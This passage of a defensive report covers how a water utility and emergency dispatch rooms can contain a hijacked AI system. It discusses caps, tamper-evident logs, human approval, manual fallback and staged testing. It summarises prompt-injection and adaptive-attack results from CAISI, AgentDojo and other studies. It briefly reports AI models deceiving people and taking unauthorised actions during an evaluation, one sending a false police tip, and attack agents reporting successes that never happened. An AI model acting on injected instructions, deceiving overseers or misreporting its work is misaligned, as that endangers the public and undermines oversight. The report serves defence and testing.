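If software puts an urgent emergency call in the slow queue, a limiter could recognise the mistake only by judging the call itself, because no physical limit has been exceeded. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in a gate for changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems. The gate can enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement about whether a change makes sense is only probably right.

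One substitute is to cap the share of cases the AI system may change. Many control rooms already sort calls with a fixed list of questions, and the result can serve as the reference for counting changes. Suppose a control room takes 60 calls an hour and lets the AI system move at most 5% of them, or three calls, into a slower queue. In the earlier example of 20 control rooms with the same hijacked model, the cap would reduce delayed patients from 120 to 60 an hour.

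That is still a lot of patients, so the control rooms should add a rule that the AI system may never lower the priority of some calls, such as those about a person who isn't breathing. They also need a cap on calls moved up, because urgent patients wait longer when too many others join their queue. A percentage cap allows for busy periods such as storms, but an attacker could raise the number of calls it allows by making hoax calls. A fixed maximum per hour would prevent that.

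Another substitute is to have a dispatcher check a random sample by a second method. Suppose half the calls go to the slow queue and the dispatcher re-sorts each of those with a probability of 20%, which comes to about six an hour. If six of them are wrong, the chance of finding at least one in the first hour is:

1 − 0.8⁶ = 74%

An attacker who misplaces only one call an hour will stay hidden for longer, but the dispatcher will still find the fifth wrong call on average. Sampling therefore limits the total harm, in addition to the cap's limit on harm per hour. Control rooms that use the same supplier's model can detect an attack sooner by pooling their results. An attack on all 20 rooms would misplace 20 calls in the first ten minutes, and the pooled sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

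These figures assume that the dispatcher recognises every error, so the dispatcher should sort each sampled call without seeing the AI system's answer. Software outside the AI system has to choose the sample, because a hijacked system that knew which calls would be checked could sort only those correctly. Sampling sets a limit only if a serious error has a fixed consequence, such as an immediate return to the order given by the standard questions. If each check takes five minutes, six checks an hour take up half of one dispatcher's time. A small control room that can't spare that time could instead let the AI system raise the priority of a limited number of calls and never lower any.

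## Detecting a takeover, stopping it and running without the AI

Hard limits cap the harm a hijacked system can do in an hour, but the harm goes on until somebody stops it. The response time in the damage formula has three parts:

response time = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

The example utility's control room needs about 30 minutes to respond once it notices a problem. Suppose staff spend 20 of those minutes deciding what to do, because the duty operator checks the readings and then phones a manager. They spend the other 10 finding out how to disable the agent and resetting the pressures. A faster detector wouldn't shorten either step. A written rule that lets the operator act alone might reduce the first step to 5 minutes, and a rehearsed procedure might reduce the second to 2. The response would then take 7 minutes, but low pressure could cut off the hospital in 10, and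 a 3-minute margin is too small to justify removing the hard limit.

### How fast intruders now move

On 30 November 2026 CISA warned about agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which AI agents carry out stages of an intrusion. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says CISA has responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The attackers use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more targets. The alert doesn't include times for the attacks, and MeriTalk notes that it doesn't include the number of incidents.

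An FBI alert of 13 November on ARTEX, one of these frameworks, reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. These are the fast cases, so they reveal little about the typical one. Elastic, a security vendor, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, according to MeriTalk. But Check Point's researchers found that agents run through ARTEX still fail and report successes that never happened, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*.

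The cases in the FBI alert involve ordinary computer systems. Attackers took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and they compromised a backup service used by many companies. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the backup service compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* mentions only attempted sign-ins.

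Those three hours give the utility warning time before the first wrong action, because privileged access to an office network does not yet harm a plant. ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may trigger alerts, but those alerts help only if somebody is watching the office network at the time.

### Records that the AI system cannot change

An attacker who controls an AI system may also control what it reports about itself. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, advises organisations to treat an agent's account of its own actions as an unverified claim and to rely on the logs of the systems that receive its commands. At the utility, the relevant log is the SCADA server's record of set-point changes. CISA recommends sending logs to a separate platform that defenders monitor and protect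 from tampering.

The platform can expose later edits by chaining the entries together:

code for entry n = hash(entry n, code for entry n − 1)

Changing an old log entry changes its code and every code after it. If the platform also sends the newest code to another organisation every hour, an attacker can't quietly recalculate the whole chain. The chain doesn't detect entries that were false when they arrived, or a log source that an attacker has switched off. An alarm should therefore go off when a source stops sending entries. CISA lists disabled security tools among the signs of an automated intrusion.

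Once the AI has its own identity in the logs, a simple comparison can detect some takeovers. Every pressure change made under that identity should match a proposal that an operator approved. A change without a match means somebody is using the AI's key or the approval software has failed. The comparison needs no learned model, but it misses an attacker who persuades the operator to approve the change.

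Without such checks, discovery can take months. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, which went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach by its agents after 84 days, although the company may have known earlier. Both cases arose during the training or evaluation of AI models.

### Comparing the system with a known good state

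CISA advises operators to record a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore a system from backup. The utility's record would hold the agent's permissions, the approved set-points, the alarm thresholds, and hashes of the model files and controller programs. A program outside the AI system would compare the current values with the record each night and list any difference that has no matching change request.

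The utility can also test the scheduling model daily by having it calculate schedules for 20 stored days and comparing them with the schedules on record. A difference means that someone has changed the model, its software or its settings. This test wouldn't work as well for the agent, because developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same ticket can produce different wording. It also won't detect tampering that happened before the utility made its record.

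Another method is to plant decoys as tripwires, such as an administrator account that nobody uses or a set-point for a non-existent pumping station. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects attack agents to touch such decoys because the agents currently favour speed over stealth, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns in a draft briefing that decoys will have to change as attackers' tools do. Tripwires raise fewer false alarms than a learned detector because staff have no reason to touch them.

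### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the utility's anomaly detector checks the plant once a minute and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal minutes. A supplier could truthfully call it 99.9% accurate on normal data. But a day has 1,440 minutes, so the detector produces about 1.4 false alarms a day, or 526 a year. If the utility suffers one real attack a year and the detector raises one alarm for it, the share of alarms that are real is:

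1 / (526 + 1) = 0.19%, or about 0.2%

Operators who have investigated 500 false alarms have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false too. Even a detector that raised a tenth as many false alarms would be right only about once in 54 alarms. CISA therefore tells operators to compare a system's expected false positives with the base rate of true positives, which they cannot learn from a supplier's accuracy figure.

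Combining signals can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of attacks and each raise a false alarm in one minute out of a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm in the same minute only about once in a million minutes.

| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting an attack | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
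| First detector alone | 526 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Both detectors, errors independent | 0.5 | 81% | 60% |
| Both detectors, 10% of false alarms share a cause | 53 | 81% | 1.5% |

The last row shows how much depends on the detectors being independent. Two detectors that both read the historian would react to the same faulty sensor or power dip. A better pair would be the anomaly detector and the comparison of set-point changes with approvals, because they use different data.

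Requiring both signals also helps an attacker, who has to evade only one detector. The utility can avoid this by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. If suspending the agent requires one hour of extra staff work, doing so after every alarm from the first detector would take 526 hours a year, which may be acceptable if it prevents one serious attack. Disconnecting the SCADA server means sending crews to the pumping stations. If that takes 50 staff-hours each time, doing it after every alarm from the first detector would take about 26,000 hours a year. Requiring two independent signals would reduce the time spent on false alarms to about 26 hours a year.

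### Giving someone the authority to act

Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that "an alert can arrive in seconds," but the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance counts approval chains among the hardest gaps to close, along with response teams that can handle one incident but face attacks at several sites at once.

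CISA recommends naming people in advance who may carry out containment actions that managers have already approved and staff have tested. The utility could write the following rules.

| Action | Evidence required | Who decides | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent's identity | One signal | Duty operator, or defensive software | Staff handle tickets themselves |
| Stop using the learned pump schedule | One signal that an operator has checked | Duty operator | Higher energy bills |
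| Cut the link between the office and the plant | Two independent signals | Duty operator, who tells a manager afterwards | No remote access or reports |
| Disconnect the SCADA server | Two independent signals, one of them from the server itself | Duty operator and duty engineer | Crews run the stations by hand |

The rules need to name a person who can cut off the AI, and a deputy, for every hour of the year. They should also state that nobody will be punished for a cut-off that proves unnecessary. Otherwise, the operator will still phone a manager first.

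Staff must be able to stop the agent even if it doesn't follow instructions, so they should revoke its identity at the SCADA server instead of telling it to stop. They also have to end its open sessions, cancel pending commands, and return each set-point to its last approved value.

### When human approval works

Human approval protects the plant only if the approver would notice and refuse a bad proposal. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence against it, suggest that people often don't.

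In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers, and could consult other sources. The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of good advice.

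Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 scans and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced readers chose the right category for 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so for 82% and 46%. An attacker could likewise build trust by leaving a system's advice correct for months before tampering with it.

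People also miss what an automated monitor fails to report. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch instruments in a flight simulation. Students with an automated aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without one. Staff who rely on the utility's anomaly detector could likewise overlook problems it misses.

None of these studies tested control-room operators against a hijacked system, so their percentages are not estimates of how often an operator would be fooled. The real task may be harder in one respect, because a malicious pressure change might be only one proposal in tens of thousands, and rare items are easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool among other objects in pictures. The searchers missed 7% of the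 tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

Having an operator approve the AI's proposals is likely to work when the operator sees three in a shift, has an hour to check each, can read the pressure on a separate gauge and may refuse without giving a reason. Approval becomes a formality when 60 proposals arrive in a shift, nearly all are right, and the only explanation comes from the AI. A hijacked model can write a convincing explanation. CISA calls it an open question whether current techniques for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology.

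Defenders of human approval reply that these failures come from poor design. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested interfaces that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than showing the AI's explanation did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so busy staff may look for ways around them.

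Asking people for approval less often should also help them judge each request. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that confining its coding agent to a restricted environment cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. The figure is the company's own and doesn't show that people judged the remaining requests any better. The case for fewer requests is still persuasive for a utility, which can choose the few actions that need approval and design the approval screen around them.

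When the AI proposes a change in street pressure, the screen could show the operator the original ticket, the pipe on a map and the reading from a separate gauge. The operator would then enter a pressure before seeing the proposed one. The utility could also mix in a few deliberately bad proposals that software blocks from reaching the plant, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. Operators would then see bad proposals more often, and the utility would learn how many they catch.

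### Running the plant without the AI

An operator will hesitate to switch off an AI system if nobody knows how to manage without it. CISA advises operators to plan how to bypass or replace each AI system. The utility might stop using the learned pump schedule when any of these occurs:

- The historian and a separate gauge differ by more than 0.2 metres for 10 minutes.
- A proposed schedule would take a reservoir below its firefighting reserve.
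- The model's files no longer match the recorded hashes.
- The model's logs stop arriving for 5 minutes.

The first fallback is the conventional scheduling program. If that or the SCADA server is also suspect, crews have to run the pumps at the stations.

Thapa and colleagues list unsafe handoffs among the ways people lose control of an AI-enabled system. An operator who takes over a plant needs to see which pumps are running, which commands are still waiting and which readings come from instruments the attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise the operator may make a decision that fits the false data but is wrong for the actual plant.

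A cyberattack forced electricity distributors in Ukraine to switch to manual operation on 23 December 2015. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes how intruders who had stolen passwords months earlier took remote control of the systems at three companies and opened circuit breakers at substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The attackers also disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, erased computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage.

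The companies sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours. But the control centres were still not fully operational more than two months later, according to *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (Zetter, 2016).

The attack did not involve AI, but it is good evidence that a manual fallback can work even when the control system is lost. The fallback worked because staff could operate the breakers on site and knew how. The attack also shows that attackers may target the fallback itself, so the utility's plan should not rely on the office network, the usual telephone system or instructions stored on a server.

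The utility can check its plan with arithmetic. Suppose it has eight pumping stations and three crews, and each visit takes 50 minutes including the drive. Visiting all eight takes three rounds, or two and a half hours. If a half-full reservoir lasts three hours at average demand, the plan leaves half an hour to notice the problem, decide what to do and call in the crews. A fourth crew would reduce the work to two rounds and save 50 minutes.

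CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to operate equipment manually. It recommends teaching them to check the AI's output by other means, such as measuring vibration, temperature or voltage, or using their own senses. The utility could run one shift a month without the AI and hold two full exercises a year, one of them at night. The exercises would reveal practical problems that don't appear in any document, such as a crew without a key to the pumping station.

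### Provoking a needless shutdown

An attacker who cannot control the AI system may still get it switched off by triggering false alarms. At the utility, someone could disturb one level signal every evening to force a return to the conventional schedule, which would waste money. More dangerously, they could trigger the alarm that disconnects the SCADA server, then immediately launch a second attack.

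If false alarms repeatedly send staff to the pumping stations, someone is likely to raise the threshold or disable the alarm, which may be what the attacker wants.

The best protection is a fallback that is safe and disrupts service so little that the utility can use it often, because an attacker then gains little by triggering it. More disruptive steps should require independent signals, as in the rules above. The utility should also investigate any needless shutdown as a possible attack and require two people to agree before anyone loosens a threshold. These measures slow the response to a real attack, so they shouldn't apply to protections against immediate physical damage. For example, a float switch should stop the pumps every time it trips, even if an attacker may be triggering it.

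### Restoring a clean system

Reinstalling everything immediately can destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in. CISA advises teams to practise collecting disk images, files and memory captures quickly. The contents of a computer's memory disappear when it loses power, so technicians should normally disconnect a suspect machine from the network and leave it running until they have copied its memory. If the machine is endangering the plant, they should stop it first, even if they lose that evidence.

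The newest backup may be compromised, because the intruder may already have been in the system when the utility made it. Investigators need to estimate when the intrusion began and choose an earlier backup, stored where the intruder couldn't change it. They should check its hash against a record kept elsewhere, install it on a rebuilt computer and replace every key and password that the old system used. If the intruder could alter readings in the historian, the utility also has to keep the affected ones out of the next retraining.

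A small utility will need outside help. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) notes that incident-response firms can be hard to hire during a surge of attacks and recommends establishing a relationship with one in advance.

The utility should set its conditions for reconnecting the AI before any incident, because managers will be under pressure to return to normal afterwards. It should reconnect the AI only after investigators have found and closed the attacker's route of entry, and the restored model has passed its tests and run for two weeks without being able to affect the plant. The utility can then bring back the components one at a time, starting with the anomaly detector and ending with the agent. If nobody can explain how the attacker took control of the agent, the utility should leave it off.

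### An incident at the water utility

In this invented incident, the utility's agent can only propose pressure changes, and a second program sends the approved values to the SCADA server under its own identity. One reservoir does not yet have a separate level gauge. The customers this reservoir supplies use 700 cubic metres an hour at night, which lowers the water level by 0.7 metres an hour when the pumps are off.

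| Time | What happens | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 14:10 | An intruder enters the office network through a supplier's account and starts scanning it. | A technician sees the alarm, takes it for another false one and leaves it until Monday. |
| 16:50 | The intruder gains administrator rights, reaches the historian and makes the reservoir's level read 1.5 metres too high. | Nobody notices. |
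| 18:00 | The scheduling model, misled by the false level, proposes leaving the pumps off from midnight to 06:00. | The duty operator accepts the schedule. |
| Saturday 00:00 | The pumps stop. The level is 4.5 metres, but the screen shows 6.0. | The operator sees a full reservoir. |
| 02:14 | With the second program's stolen key, the intruder orders a drop from 5 bar to 3 in a residential district. A hard limit allows only 0.2 bar every 10 minutes. | |
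| 02:15 | The log comparison finds a change that nobody approved. | The operator checks the log and the district's pressure gauge. |
| 02:20 | | The operator suspends the program's identity, then resets the pressure to 5 bar. |
| 02:30 | Someone tries to use the decoy administrator account. | With two independent signals, the operator cuts the link to the office network and calls the duty engineer. |
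| 02:45 | | The engineer declares all historian data suspect and sends crews to read the reservoir gauges. |
| 03:30 | A crew finds 2.05 metres of water where the screen shows 3.55. | The crew starts the pumps by hand. |
| 04:30 | The level is rising by 0.5 metres an hour. | Technicians copy the historian's memory and disks. |
| 06:00 | The morning peak begins with the level at 3.3 metres. | Day staff arrive, and crews stay at the stations. |
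| 08:00 | | The manager informs the supplier, the incident-response firm and the authorities, which may set reporting deadlines. |
| 14:00 | A comparison with the known good state finds one altered alarm threshold. | Engineers restore it and look for other changes. |
| Following week | Investigators trace the entry to the supplier's account. | Staff replace all keys, rebuild the historian and run the conventional scheduling program. |
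| Weeks 3 to 6 | The restored model runs without affecting the plant. | The utility reconnects the detector, then the scheduling model. The agent stays off until the supplier has secured its account. |

The staff dealt with the pressure change within minutes, but the false level readings went unnoticed for more than ten hours. Without the crew's visit, the pumps would have restarted at 06:00 with 0.3 metres of water left. That would have been too late to keep up with the morning peak, and the reservoir would have run dry at about 07:00. A separate level gauge would have exposed the false readings on Friday afternoon, before the model proposed the schedule.

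## Testing whether the protections hold

In the invented incident at the water utility, several protections worked, but a reservoir still almost ran dry. Testing the scheduling model alone would not have revealed the missing level gauge, because the model calculated a reasonable schedule from a false reading. So the utility needs to test the whole system, including the sensors, the hard limits and the people on shift.

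Testing can proceed in six stages. The early stages are cheap and cannot harm the plant, so testers should use them to remove as many faults as possible before starting the later ones.

| Stage | What the utility does | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Lists who might attack, with what access, and what harm they could do | Missing protections | Whether the existing ones work |
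| Offline attacks | Gives hostile tickets and false readings to copies of the models | How often a model produces a harmful output | Whether that output would hurt anyone |
| Simulator | Connects the models to a simulated water network | How far and how fast harm would spread | Faults in real equipment or in the simulator's assumptions |
| Hardware in the loop | Connects real controllers and limiters to the simulated network | Delays and wrongly set limits | A stuck float or worn pump at a particular site |
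| Limited live trial | Runs the system in one district under tight limits | Trouble with real data and workloads | Resistance to attack, if nobody attacks |
| Exercise with the AI switched off | Runs the plant by conventional automation or by hand | The real response time and any lost skills | How staff react when they do not expect an exercise |

ASD's ACSC recommends starting the threat model from current catalogues of attacks, such as MITRE ATLAS, which covers techniques for attacking AI systems. The example utility might list a contractor who can file tickets, an intruder who can write to the historian, and an employee of the scheduling model's supplier. Testers play each of these people in the later stages. They should also assume, for each protection in turn, that it has already failed, for example by starting one test with a stolen key.

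### Attacking copies of the models

An offline test can replay recorded work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan used 85 recorded runs by coding agents and personal assistants. Gray Swan added a hostile instruction to each run at a point where an outsider could realistically insert text, then let the tested model continue from there. The attack counted as successful if the model achieved the attacker's goal in its next turn. The report warns that a model may behave unexpectedly when it continues another model's work. The utility could replay last year's tickets in the same way, but a one-turn test would miss harm that builds up over several steps.

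Testers should record near misses as well as failures. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) tested a system that can choose only from a declared list of decisions. Hostile text shifted the probabilities of those decisions but seldom changed which one the system chose. Still, the study concludes that a restricted list alone does not establish that a system is resistant, and it recommends measuring how far the correct decision's probability exceeded those of the alternatives. Suppose the utility's agent rates a genuine emergency as urgent with a probability of 95%, and a hostile sentence cuts this to 55%. The agent still passes, but a slightly more effective sentence might make it fail.

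The copies need a network with no route to the plant or the internet. Two commercial models took unauthorised actions and tried to deceive real people during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Stratfor's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026).

### The CAISI experiments

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much the choice of attack affects test results. Its experiments used AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, an agent encounters hidden instructions while doing a legitimate task, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries them out.

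The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest attack already available succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks. They measured these attacks on other workspace tasks they had set aside. This matters because an attack tuned to one task might fail on all the others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

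CAISI also looked separately at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but success rates and harm varied widely between tasks. Running the malicious program was easy to trigger and very damaging. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

Developers have since replaced that model several times, so the percentages are out of date. The method is still useful. Testers write new attacks for the system under test, measure them on fresh tasks, repeat them and report each kind of harm separately.

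### What a low success rate means

If each attack attempt independently succeeds with probability p, an attacker's chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula that gives the chance that a test includes a backdoor's trigger. If p is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a contractor could file that many tickets in a year.

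Repeated attempts at the same attack are not independent. With an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 25 attempts in the CAISI experiment would almost always have succeeded, but the measured rate was 80%. Some tasks probably resisted the same attack nearly every time. The formula can therefore overstate the threat from someone who only repeats one text.

Attacks may still succeed occasionally even if none succeeded in testing. If the true success rate were about 1%, 300 trials would still produce no successes about one time in 20. After 300 trials without a success, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

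| Trials, all without a success | Highest true rate at 95% confidence | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

### Why these figures are optimistic

Both calculations are too optimistic if the attacker adapts. The first calculation assumes that later attempts are no better than earlier ones, although an attacker can learn from every failure. The second covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried, while a real attacker will look for one they missed. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed how badly defences can do once attackers adapt, and tests from 2026 confirm it.

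*IterInject* (2026) tested 248 cases on each of four models. The starting attacks succeeded in 19 of the 992 cases, or 1.9%. After a program revised the failed attacks using feedback, the total rose to 635, or 64%, and the first success came on the third attempt on average. If each attempt had an independent 1.9% chance of success, an attacker would need about 53 attempts to have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

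*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, November 2026) describes a program meant to cover more of the attacks that testers might miss. It works through 132 ways of writing an injection and revises the ones that fail. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 4.1% of the scenarios tested with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 10.4% of those with Qwen3.6-35B, an openly available model. The program succeeded in more than 70% of the Qwen scenarios, with several hundred attempts allowed for each. It had access to the user's task and the result of every attempt, so Damianakis and Psounis caution that their figures do not estimate the risk in ordinary use.

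In one reported test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker concentrated on a single technique. A supplier's test report should therefore also state which techniques the testers tried.

Human attackers achieved similar results in a competition sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model. Only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

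Successful attacks can also be reused. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found one such text therefore has much better odds than 1 in 200. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so an attacker can practise on a different model, where the utility won't see the failed attempts.

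Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so the competition does not measure how often real attacks succeed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that a model's resistance to attack did not consistently match its general ability. A utility therefore cannot assume a more capable model is safer.

Methods for testing agents are still immature. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government AI institutes, ran a joint exercise mainly to find problems with the methods rather than to compare models. ASD's ACSC warns that small changes in wording can alter an evaluation's result. A difference of one or two percentage points between suppliers' scores is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them.

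### From a harmful output to physical damage

The simulator shows what a bad output would do to pressures and water levels. Testers can use it to empty a reservoir hundreds of times under different conditions, which they could never do at the plant. CISA says virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not need modelling. Real controllers are still necessary to find faults in the equipment, such as a limiter that miscounts changes.

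In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used such a set-up to test whether AI agents with network access could cause physical harm. They connected four commercial controllers to simulated tanks and heating processes. An agent changed a value that the process used in 137 of 240 runs, but held the process in a harmful state for 30 seconds in only 75. Counting accepted commands as harm would have overstated the number of harmful runs by more than 80%.

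Several of their precautions would suit the utility:

- Before any attack, they ran each set-up for an hour without interference to check that it stayed stable.
- They ran a scripted attack to prove that the harm was possible. Without this check, a faulty test rig could make a system look secure.
- They restored the controllers and the simulated process after every run, then checked the values.
- They judged the result from a separate recording of the process and ignored the agent's own account.

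After changing a relevant value, attacking agents with more detailed process data reached their goal 64.0% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the others. So if an intruder could read the utility's historian, testers should be able to read it as well. The simulated processes were simplified, so these rates can't be used to predict what would happen at a real plant.

### Testing with real staff

In the live trial, the scheduling model might control one reservoir's schedule for a month, with a crew nearby and a written rule for when to stop. A month without incident provides little evidence that the protections would hold against an attack, so testers should stage attacks, for example by filing hostile tickets while software blocks any resulting change from reaching the plant.

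The exercise measures response time, which the utility has only estimated so far. Managers can tell staff to expect an exercise this month without naming the day. An observer starts timing at the first simulated wrong action and records how long each part of the response takes.

If four exercises take 7, 9, 12 and 32 minutes, the utility should use the slowest result, not the average of 15 minutes. Four exercises are too few to establish the worst case, so the utility should leave a wide margin.

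### Pass criteria based on harm

The utility should set its pass marks before testing, or managers may be tempted to adjust them to fit the results. Three measures relate directly to harm:

- Largest damage reached: the worst outcome in any test, measured for example in person-hours without water.
- Response time: the slowest result from the exercises, compared with the shortest time to harm.
- Share of attacks stopped by hard limits alone: testers hold valid keys, every approval goes through and nobody reacts to alarms.

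Suppose the utility disables every protection except the hard limits and runs 40 attacks. In 24 of them, the attacker tries to cut off customers by lowering the pressure, and in the other 16, by emptying a reservoir. The table combines the results with those of the exercises.

| Measure | Pass mark | Attacks on pressure | Attacks on reservoirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest damage reached | Nobody loses water | Low pressure in two districts, but nobody loses water | 100,000 people lose water for 2 hours |
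| Slowest response | Half the time to harm | 32 minutes (limit: 60) | 5 hours (limit: 1.5) |
| Stopped by hard limits alone | All | 24 of 24 | 14 of 16 |

The hard limits stopped 38 of the 40 attacks, but the system should not be deployed yet, because an attacker who knows its weak point has no reason to try the attacks that fail. Both successful attacks falsified the level of the reservoir that has no separate gauge. That reservoir's limiter also took its reading from the historian, so it relied on the same false level. The reservoir started half full and ran dry after three hours, and staff learned of the problem only then, when a simulated customer called. A crew took 50 minutes to reach the station and start the pumps, and the simulator added 70 minutes for restoring the supply. In total, the outage caused 200,000 person-hours without water.

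Switching to the conventional scheduling program would not solve the problem, because it would calculate a similar schedule from the same false level. The utility could fit a float switch that starts the pumps before the water falls too low. It should then repeat all 16 reservoir attacks, since the new equipment might cause a new fault. Until the system passes, a crew should read the reservoir's level on site before the operator accepts a schedule.

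A good score for the language model could not offset this failure. Even if the agent also resisted 300 hostile tickets, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. But a successful ticket could only make the agent propose a wrong change on the contractor's current job, and an operator would have to approve it. The utility can accept that risk because the possible harm is small.

### When to test again

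A passed test applies only to the setup the utility tested. Zhou and colleagues repeated their preliminary checks whenever a change to the controller program, the process model or the reset procedure could affect the results. The utility can decide in advance which stage of testing to restart from after each kind of change, and then run the later stages that the change could affect.

| Change | Restart at |
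|---|---|
| New permissions, tools or set-points | Threat model |
| A newly published kind of attack | Threat model |
| New model version or new instructions for the agent | Offline attacks |
| New pumps, pipes or patterns of demand | Simulator |
| New sensor, controller program or hard-limit setting | Hardware in the loop |
| New shift pattern or fewer staff at night | Exercise with the AI switched off |

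For a model that the supplier hosts, the contract should fix the version or require notice of changes early enough for a retest.

The utility should also repeat the offline attacks at least once a year, even if it has changed nothing, because testers may find much better attacks against an unchanged model, as the CAISI experiments showed. If a component fails a retest, the utility should stop it from acting or making recommendations until it passes.

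## What laws and official standards require

The utility chose its own pass marks for those tests, but the law also requires some of the protections it tested. General cybersecurity laws already cover AI decision systems in many critical public functions, because these systems are part of the computer networks on which the service depends. AI-specific laws require more, but the most relevant European requirements will not apply until December 2027. Most of the detailed technical advice is voluntary.

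### Which systems are high-risk under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act includes two kinds that matter here:

- AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity
- AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities

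These systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect and postponed the duties. The law firm summary White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, including both kinds above
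- **2 August 2028** for AI that serves as a safety component of a product under EU product-safety law, such as a medical device

For machinery and civil aviation, the EU has to write the AI requirements into each sector's own rules, so an air traffic tool will have to meet them only through aviation law. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a system already in service when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

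The amendment also redefined "safety component" to mean a component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, automation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

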